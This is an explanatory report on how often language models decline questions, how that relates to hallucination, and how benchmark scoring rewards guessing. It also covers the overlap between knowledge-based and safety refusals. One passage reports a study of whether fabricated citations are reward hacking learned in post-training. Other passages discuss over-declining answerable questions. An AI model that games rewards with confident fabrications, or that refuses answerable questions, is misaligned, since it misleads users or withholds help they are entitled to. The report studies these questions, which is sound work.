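# Do language models that rarely decline questions hallucinate more? Evidence from tests without tools

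## What counts as declining, answering and hallucinating

A language model is a computer program that produces text word by word, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They sometimes make confident, plausible statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper written mostly at OpenAI, opens with an example. On 11 November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard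 Group Buy". All three made up their answers. PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and a chatbot that didn't know this could have said so or asked where the initials came from.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, left 83% of them unanswered, while Mistral-Nemo left 1% unanswered. Whether a model that rarely declines hallucinates more depends a good deal on what one counts.

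Tests without tools give the cleanest evidence, because the model has no search engine, documents or way to run code and must answer from what it learned in training. One large test is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built at the testing company Artificial Analysis, which has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Another is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, whereas Kalai and colleagues gave the models only the question when they ran SimpleQA in its ordinary form. How often a model declines depends on both the model and its prompt, so figures from two benchmarks may not be comparable.

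### Declining and safety refusal

In this report, declining means giving no answer because of uncertainty or missing information. Papers also call this abstaining, or record it as "not attempted". Safety refusals, where the model turns a request down because it judges the request harmful, don't count as declining, though the literature often uses one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three grounds for abstention: the question may be unanswerable as put, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. This report counts only the first two as declining.

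Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety can look identical from the outside. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with matched questions built from shared templates, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is fictional, no one could know the number. If the target is real and sensitive, the model may well have an answer but should not give it. They paired each question with a near-identical control that a model can properly answer, which gave 213 sets of four. They then compared the internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt) of six models.

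Those activations shift between the control and the question that triggers a refusal, and the shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also worked on refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on lack of knowledge reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers ambiguous questions, likewise reports partly shared directions. So it is possible that safety training makes a model say "I don't know" more often without making it any better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

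Benchmarks do not always separate safety refusals from admissions of not knowing. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience classify an answer as "not attempted" when the model "refuses, omits, or explicitly states it does not know". A safety refusal on a question about health or computer security would presumably be classified the same way. This hardly matters for trivia, but it matters more for models with heavy safeguards. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis kept the older model's answers, so the published score combines results from both models.

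### Four outcomes of a factual question

Jackson and colleagues sort every response into four groups. They illustrate the groups with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Outcome | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" |
| Partly correct: accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Wrong | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
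| Declined | "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" |

The boundaries between these groups are less clear than they look in the table. The AA-Omniscience grader marks NumPy version "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0". Hedged answers are even harder to classify. Asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, a model might reply that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader still has to record the reply as declined because the model said it didn't know.

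SimpleQA has no "partly correct" group and is stricter about hedging. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If a model correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it is not totally sure, its answer is wrong because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. The reply about the barns would probably be wrong under this rule too. A model that often hedges could therefore appear to decline questions on one test and answer them wrongly on the other.

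Not every wrong answer is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say at the end of 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. They would call this a factual error rather than a hallucination, because it is false but agrees with the training data. A description of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed would be a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues against splitting definitions along these lines and proposes treating them all as versions of one fault, an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output.

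*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a correct answer can also fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers omits a valid variant. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of the questions in their own test, SimpleQA, are faulty. But they avoided the Olympics problem by requiring questions whose answers do not change over time, so wrong answers on tests like theirs are a fair, though imperfect, proxy for hallucinations.

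### The measures, on a hundred questions

A hypothetical cautious model is asked 100 questions. It gets 40 right, 5 partly right and 35 wrong, and declines 20. If the same model, with the same knowledge, had to answer every question, it might get 4 of those 20 right, 1 partly right and 15 wrong. With its other 80 answers unchanged, the totals would be 44 right, 6 partly right, 50 wrong and none declined.

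| Measure | How to compute it | Cautious | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | all answers, of any quality ÷ all questions | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 40% | 44% |
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 35% | 50% |
| Accuracy when attempted | correct ÷ questions answered | 50% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | wrong ÷ all responses not fully correct | 58% | 89% |

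Accuracy is the figure most benchmarks lead with, and it is the only one in the table by which the model improved. It treats a declined question and a wrong answer alike, so fifteen new errors leave no mark on it. (Some benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers instead.)

The term "hallucination rate" in the last row has no settled meaning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition of the benchmark, still uses the definition in the table, which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get fully right. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted questions. In a chart of their SimpleQA results, Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions, as does OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate. The cautious model above therefore has a hallucination rate of 58%, 44% or 35% under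 these three definitions, respectively.

The choice of rate can change how real models compare. On the Wikipedia questions, Bang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for GPT-4o, so the two look about equally prone to hallucinating. But Llama answered only 17% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 96%, so Llama gave wrong answers to about 8% of all the questions and GPT-4o to about 43%. By the AA-Omniscience formula, the rates are roughly 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also got six times as many questions right (53% against 9%), which none of these three rates measures.

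### What holds by definition

Every question ends in exactly one of the four groups, so

attempt rate = correct + partly correct + wrong,

with each term a share of all questions, and whatever is left over is the share declined. The figures that OpenAI gives for SimpleQA, which has no partly correct answers, show the sum at work. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%; gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The attempt rates are 99% and 48%, and the gap of 51 points has to reappear somewhere among the answers. Here 2 points of it are correct answers and 49 are wrong ones.

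If a model's knowledge and existing answers stay the same, answering more questions can only add correct, partly correct or wrong answers. The share of all questions it answers wrongly therefore cannot fall, and it rises unless every extra answer is at least partly correct. This follows from the definitions, so we learn nothing about language models from an experiment that only confirms it.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate depends more directly on how often a model declines. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Apart from errors, that denominator consists mainly of declined questions. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right and one wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. If two models have the same accuracy and neither gives partly correct answers, the one with the higher attempt rate must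 have the higher hallucination rate. When a chart shows the two rates rising together across many models, this formula is part of the reason.

### Four claims

The suspicion that models which rarely decline hallucinate more bundles together several claims, and they need different evidence:

1. More attempts mean more wrong answers.
2. The extra answers are mostly wrong.
3. Among models with equal knowledge, those that decline less hallucinate more.
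4. Answering everything makes whole tasks fail.

By the arithmetic above, a single model that attempts more questions will almost certainly give more wrong answers. This assumes that its answers to the questions it would have attempted anyway stay the same, but an instruction to answer everything may change those too.

Whether the extra answers are mostly wrong has to be tested, because it depends on how well a model picks the questions to decline. In the invented example, 15 of the 20 were wrong. If 15 had been right instead, the model would have been over-declining, meaning that it declined questions it could have answered correctly. Bang and colleagues treat all declining on their Wikipedia questions this way. They assume that the answers were in the training data, so they call every declined question a "false refusal".

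Comparing models with equal knowledge is difficult because knowledge is hard to observe. Accuracy is a poor proxy because it changes with the attempt rate (40% and 44% above, for a model with the same knowledge both times). Matching models on accuracy also brings back the algebra of the previous section, which makes the claim true whatever the models are like. A fair test needs an estimate of a model's knowledge that does not depend on how often it declines. One could, for example, require every model to answer every question and match them on the resulting accuracy.

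Even if more attempts bring more wrong answers, the claim about whole tasks does not follow. Many tasks give no credit for stopping. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of 2,294 software problems taken from GitHub, scores an incorrect patch the same as a response that expresses uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues note. A model that says it cannot find the bug is certain to fail, while one that guesses has some chance of passing. A wrong answer in the middle of a longer job may also do no damage if a later check exposes it or no later step depends on it. But it may instead spoil the rest of the job when asking the user one question would have saved it.

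## Theory: why guessing produces errors and why accuracy rewards it

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of its training text. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if its training text contains none. In their account, post-training should remove these statements, but developers judge their models largely by accuracy, which never scores a guess lower than declining to answer and scores it higher if it is right. The argument first appeared in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and the *Nature* version followed in 2026.

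### Judging answers and generating them

A model that generates only valid answers must in effect be able to tell valid answers from errors, so if telling them apart is hard, generating only valid ones is hard too. Kalai and colleagues formalize this with a yes/no test of whether a text is valid. They assume the training text is a finite sample from a larger, error-free body of writing. Half of the texts in the test are valid and drawn at random from that larger body. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely.

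Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If E different errors are possible, the model accepts each text to which it gives a probability above 1/E, and it rejects the rest. Theorem 1 ties its mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the chance that the model produces an error when it generates text.
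- The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text.
- V/E is the number of possible valid texts divided by the number of possible errors. For a birthday it is tiny, because one date is right and 364 are wrong.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model accepts, and add up how often the model generates them and how often they occur in the larger body of writing. δ is the gap between the two totals.

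Suppose, for example, that the training sample omits a man's birthday and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It misclassifies the valid half of the test and gets the other half right, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

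A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors on this question. This is consistent with the theorem. The model would put all its probability on a reply that the question never receives in the larger body of writing, so δ would be 1. To avoid errors on such questions, a model has to depart from the text it learned to imitate.

The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above it, the model's mistakes on the test are the errors it accepts. The E errors make up half of the test in equal shares, so each is 1/(2E) of it. The model generates each accepted error with a probability of more than 1/E, which is over twice that share. Its rate of generating errors above the cutoff is therefore at least twice its rate of test mistakes there.

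Below the cutoff, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rejects. Since the larger body of writing contains no errors, twice the share of these mistakes equals the total probability of texts below the cutoff in that body. The model assigns texts below the cutoff the same total probability, to within δ. Valid texts contribute at most V/E to the model's total, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors, and adding the results for texts above and below the cutoff gives the theorem.

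The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling all those probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions. Training would tend to make such an easy improvement. They compare the condition to a minimal requirement for a weather forecaster, that the average forecast chance of rain match the share of days when it rains.

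In this account, different kinds of error have different causes. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely misspell. Counting letters also follows a rule, but models that read words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, may have trouble applying it. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the prompt requested a number only if the model knew. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and finds the single D. Birthdays follow no pattern, so reasoning cannot recover one that the model never saw.

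### Facts that appear only once

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Their Theorem 3 assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here the share seen once is the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term subtracts about another half point. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

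Facts seen only once matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts the model has not seen at all. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people who come up only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not include that person's birthday. The next mention someone writes is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the collection. Statisticians call this 20% the missing mass. If the model gives a date for these people, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

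In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues extend Turing's estimate to text that sometimes contains "I don't know". They also construct a simple model that nearly attains the bound, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in this setting. The model memorises every answer in its training data. On a question that the data never answer, it says "I don't know" as often as that response appears for the question in the larger body of writing, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

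This construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate made-up answers. Suppose that writers who discuss a minor official's birthday say 30% of the time that they don't know it. A calibrated model that never saw the date will also say it doesn't know 30% of the time, and will make up a date the other 70%. It declines as often as the writers did, regardless of what it knows.

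The bound leaves much unexplained. Country capitals appear in training data many times, so the bound for them is zero, which fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that most references to books and articles should also appear repeatedly, because authors publicise their work, yet language models are well known for making up references. They suggest that the model stores these facts poorly, as it does with letters. If so, the share of facts seen once can't predict how often a model hallucinates in general.

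### The test by Miao and Kearns

The result on facts seen once builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved a version without questions or declined answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) tested that version experimentally.

Miao and Kearns began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Such a model can easily produce a false record by starting with one film's details and finishing with another's. Miao and Kearns varied the repetition in the training data so that the share of records appearing only once ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly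 in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times, late in training, cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model and kept its accuracy about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

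These results support the direction of the theory, but they don't confirm that 20% of facts seen once means 20% wrong. In the film experiment, hallucination rose only half as fast as the share of facts seen once. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too, but it shows how loosely the two can be related. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model and data, so they use the bound as a guide. Their models were also far smaller than current chatbots, and their film records and biographies never left an answer out. The check was not fully independent either, since *PNAS* lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of the two people who proved the original theorem.

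### Why accuracy rewards a guess

The second part of the theory concerns tests that give one point for a correct response and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Observation 1 in the *Nature* paper is that declining is never the best response on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

The proof starts from the fact that declining always scores zero. Every question has a finite list of possible responses, at least one of which is correct, so the model must assign at least one response a nonzero probability of being correct. Giving that response therefore has a higher expected score than declining. For an unknown birthday, guessing gains only 1/365 of a point on average, but such gains add up over thousands of questions.

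This kind of grading also rewards unwarranted precision. Someone who only vaguely knows a date will score nothing for "sometime in autumn" but might score a point for "September 30".

OpenAI argues that even better models will sometimes have to choose between guessing and declining, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. The OpenAI preprint adds that guessing still scores better than declining when a model has a search engine but the search finds nothing useful.

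To remove the incentive, the test has to make errors cost something. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, a correct one earns 1 and declining earns 0. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. With L = 0 the threshold is zero, which is ordinary accuracy. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for declining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and errors earn nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

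No single value of L suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. But any L above zero creates some incentive to decline, which accuracy does not.

### Chow's rule and the cost of answering more

Kalai and colleagues credit the threshold rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Chow's rule is to accept the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise to reject the case. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

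Researchers in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, plot the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. They rank questions by the model's confidence, let it answer only the share it is most confident about, and plot the error rate among those answers as the share grows. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 of them, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of the last 30.

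| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| 70 | 56 | 14 | 20% | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 38% | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |

The first and fourth columns give the points on the curve. Accuracy is highest when the model answers every question, even though 24 of its last 30 answers are wrong. The best choice is to answer 70 questions when L = 1 and 40 when L = 3 or L = 9.

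All of this depends on how well the model's confidence separates questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. If the same model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the curve would be flat, with about 38% of its answers wrong however many it gave. Declining more questions would still reduce the number of errors, but it would reduce the number of right answers in the same proportion.

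### Ten influential benchmarks

How much Observation 1 matters in practice depends on how people score models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards they considered influential: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

Of the nine benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests, and BBH mixes multiple choice with exact matching. MATH and Omni-MATH compare a model's solution with a known answer, as does much of Humanity's Last Exam. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions, and SWE-bench runs tests on a software patch.

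The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points. A "fair" reply gets 5 or 6, even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore earn some credit but still score below an answer that is partly made up.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem, because a model could answer every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

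The review covers a small, hand-picked selection of tests, based on leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. One of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. In one, the question is who probably planted a bomb, when the only information is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. But the review supports the narrower point that the best-known scores mostly gave models no reason to decline.

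### From an incentive to a cause

The two parts of the theory are about different models, and neither directly describes the assistants that people use. The lower bound concerns pretrained models with a small δ. Post-training can change δ. A chart in the OpenAI preprint shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its results closely before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. The preprint also describes a system that could never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of known questions and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. So the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in an assistant, and it sets no minimum error rate for one that rarely declines.

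In Theorem 1, a "calibrated" model is one that reproduces the frequencies of the text it learned from. An assistant that declines whenever it is unsure would be badly calibrated in that sense, but it could still estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. The threshold rule requires this second ability, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration.

The second part has a larger gap. Observation 1 shows that guessing maximises a model's accuracy, but not that real models guess because of how benchmarks score them. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms to optimise benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Santosh Vempala, the only one of the four authors not employed by OpenAI, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about the OpenAI preprint. The *Nature* version adds experiments on SimpleQA, but these change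 the prompt and filter the answers of finished models without changing how the models are trained.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that guessing could also come from the preferences of human raters, which guide much of post-training. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and a model trained on their choices may learn the same preference. If this is the main cause, changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would help only to the extent that developers also changed what they ask of raters.

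Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI, Zhang worked there before moving to Isara Laboratories, and Vempala is at Georgia Tech. Anyone can check the proofs, so these affiliations matter mainly for the claim that benchmarks help hallucination persist. That claim shifts some of the responsibility from the companies that train models to the people who write tests.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence that models learn to make things up because training rewards it. He objects that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two by experiment. Using 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine, he compared twelve saved versions of openly available models from before and after post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after.

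That increase would be expected if post-training rewarded answers that merely look well supported. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the sources existed. It scored the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But he had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and it didn't. Asking for citations also increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models, which may simply show that they had learned to follow instructions. Only one person checked the labels behind his automated judge, so the exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

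## Scores that count wrong answers, and what they do to a ranking

Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which behaved very differently. The researchers told neither model how they would score a wrong or declined answer, a setup they call a closed rubric. An open rubric states the scoring in the question.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
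|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points, too large a gap to be due to chance. It got about 200 more questions right and about 2,400 more wrong, or roughly twelve extra errors for each extra correct answer. OpenAI's earlier figures for the two models differ somewhat but show the same pattern.

### The pair under five simple scores

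A reliability score is any single score that treats a wrong answer as worse than a declined question. Researchers have proposed many, and most can be calculated from just the three shares above. The hallucination rate below is AA-Omniscience's, without the term for partly correct answers.

| Score | How to compute it | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
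| Accuracy when attempted | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Net score | correct − wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Penalty score, L = 3 | correct − 3 × wrong | −46.4 | −209.8 |

GPT-5-mini leads on every row except the first. Its answers were right about twice as often as o4-mini's. When o4-mini didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one rather than declining to answer.

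Wei and colleagues suggested the penalty score when they published SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues adopted it for AA-Omniscience with the penalty set at 1 and named the result the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. The formula is older than either benchmark. Wen and colleagues list it in their survey as "effective reliability" and trace it to work from 2022.

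The negative net scores of both models don't mean that they do more harm than good in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so the test consists of questions that such models tend to get wrong. The two models would score higher on easier questions, and the gap between them could be much smaller.

### The penalty at which the ranking flips

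No one has to choose a penalty in order to compare two models. The penalty scores of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are equal when

16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L

which gives L = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. If a wrong answer costs less than 8% of what a right one is worth, o4-mini is the better model on this test. If it costs more, GPT-5-mini is better, and no larger penalty reverses the order again, because each score falls in a straight line as L rises. On OpenAI's earlier figures the break-even point is lower still, about 0.04.

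By the threshold rule, a penalty of 0.08 would justify answering any question with a better than 7.6% chance of success. Few people who look up a fact would want an answer that unlikely to be right. So GPT-5-mini ranks first under almost any choice of L, although that choice is a matter of judgement.

Other pairs are less one-sided. Five of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 show how the order can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. All figures except those in the last two columns are percentages.

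| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 | −182.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −52.2 |

GPT-4o is second on accuracy and fourth on net score. It ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.38, so people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Claude 3 Sonnet moves the furthest, from last on accuracy to first at L = 3.

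The top-ranked model comes first because it answered so few questions. Careful choice of questions doesn't explain its rank, since only 23% of its answers were right, compared with 47% for o1-preview. On the questions they attempted, none of these models came near the 75% success rate needed to break even under a penalty of 3. On a test this hard, a ranking that uses a large penalty mostly reflects how often models decline to answer.

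### The F-score and the guesses it still rewards

Wei and colleagues also offered the F-score, which requires no choice of penalty. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted (twice their product divided by their sum). A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only a handful of easy questions. GPT-5-mini is again narrowly ahead, at 23.4% to o4-mini's 20.9%.

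Google uses the same score for its revised set of 1,000 questions, as explained in *SimpleQA Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself. Wei and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One answers every question and gets 30% right, so its F-score is 30%. The other is right on 80% of the questions it attempts, and it needs to get only 19% of all questions right to reach the same F-score.

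The F-score discourages some guesses, but fewer than one might expect. Written in numbers of questions, with c correct, i wrong and n declined, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Suppose the model now answers one of the questions it had declined, with a chance p of being right. The number declined falls by one, and either c or i rises by one. In both cases the bottom of the fraction rises by exactly 1. The top rises by 2 if the answer is right and by nothing if it is wrong, so on average it rises by 2p. If D stands for the old bottom, the new F-score is on average

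(2c + 2p) / (D + 1)

This is larger than the old score, 2c/D, whenever p is larger than c/D, half the old score. GPT-5-mini, which scores 23.4%, would therefore raise its expected score with any further answer that has a better than 11.7% chance of being right. A penalty score with L at about 0.13 would set the same threshold.

Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with spotting the problem, prove that answering always raises the expected F-score when the model's confidence is above 50%. This is correct, because the threshold is half the F-score and so can't exceed 50%, but it hides how much lower the threshold is for a weak model. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, had already derived the corresponding rule for programs that sort items into two classes. If the program's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the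 best F-score it can achieve. If the program cannot tell which items belong to the class, its best strategy is to put every item in the class, which for a language model means answering every question.

The threshold is also lower for models with lower F-scores. To maximize its score, a model with an F-score of 90% should decline whenever it is less than 45% sure, while one with an F-score of 10% should answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. The models that know least therefore have the least incentive to decline, even though they have the most questions to decline.

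In the 2024 results, models with similar F-scores had very different rates of wrong answers. GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 38.4% compared with 35.0%, although its share of wrong answers was 25 percentage points higher and its share of right answers only 9 points higher. o1-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly tied at 9.4% and 9.2%, but o1-mini answered 63% of all the questions wrongly and Claude 3 Sonnet 19%.

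### A score that weights errors by the attempt rate

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, took a different approach. They wanted a score that would push silent models to answer more and talkative ones to answer less. They begin with truthfulness, the share of questions that a model either gets right or declines. GPT-5-mini's truthfulness is 79.2% and o4-mini's is 23.2%. Their overall score, which they simply call reliability, is

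reliability = attempt rate × truthfulness + (1 − attempt rate) × accuracy

A model that answers nearly everything thus gets a score close to its truthfulness, where errors count against it. One that answers almost nothing gets a score close to its accuracy, where declining earns no credit. For the two OpenAI models:

- GPT-5-mini: 0.368 × 79.2 + 0.632 × 16.0 = 39.3%
- o4-mini: 0.974 × 23.2 + 0.026 × 20.6 = 23.1%

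The formula has a simpler form. Truthfulness is accuracy plus the share declined, and substituting this in gives

reliability = accuracy + attempt rate × share declined

The second term is a bonus that depends only on how many questions the model answers. It is zero for a model that answers everything or nothing, and it peaks at 25 points when the model answers half. GPT-5-mini gets 23.3 of its 39.3 points from this bonus.

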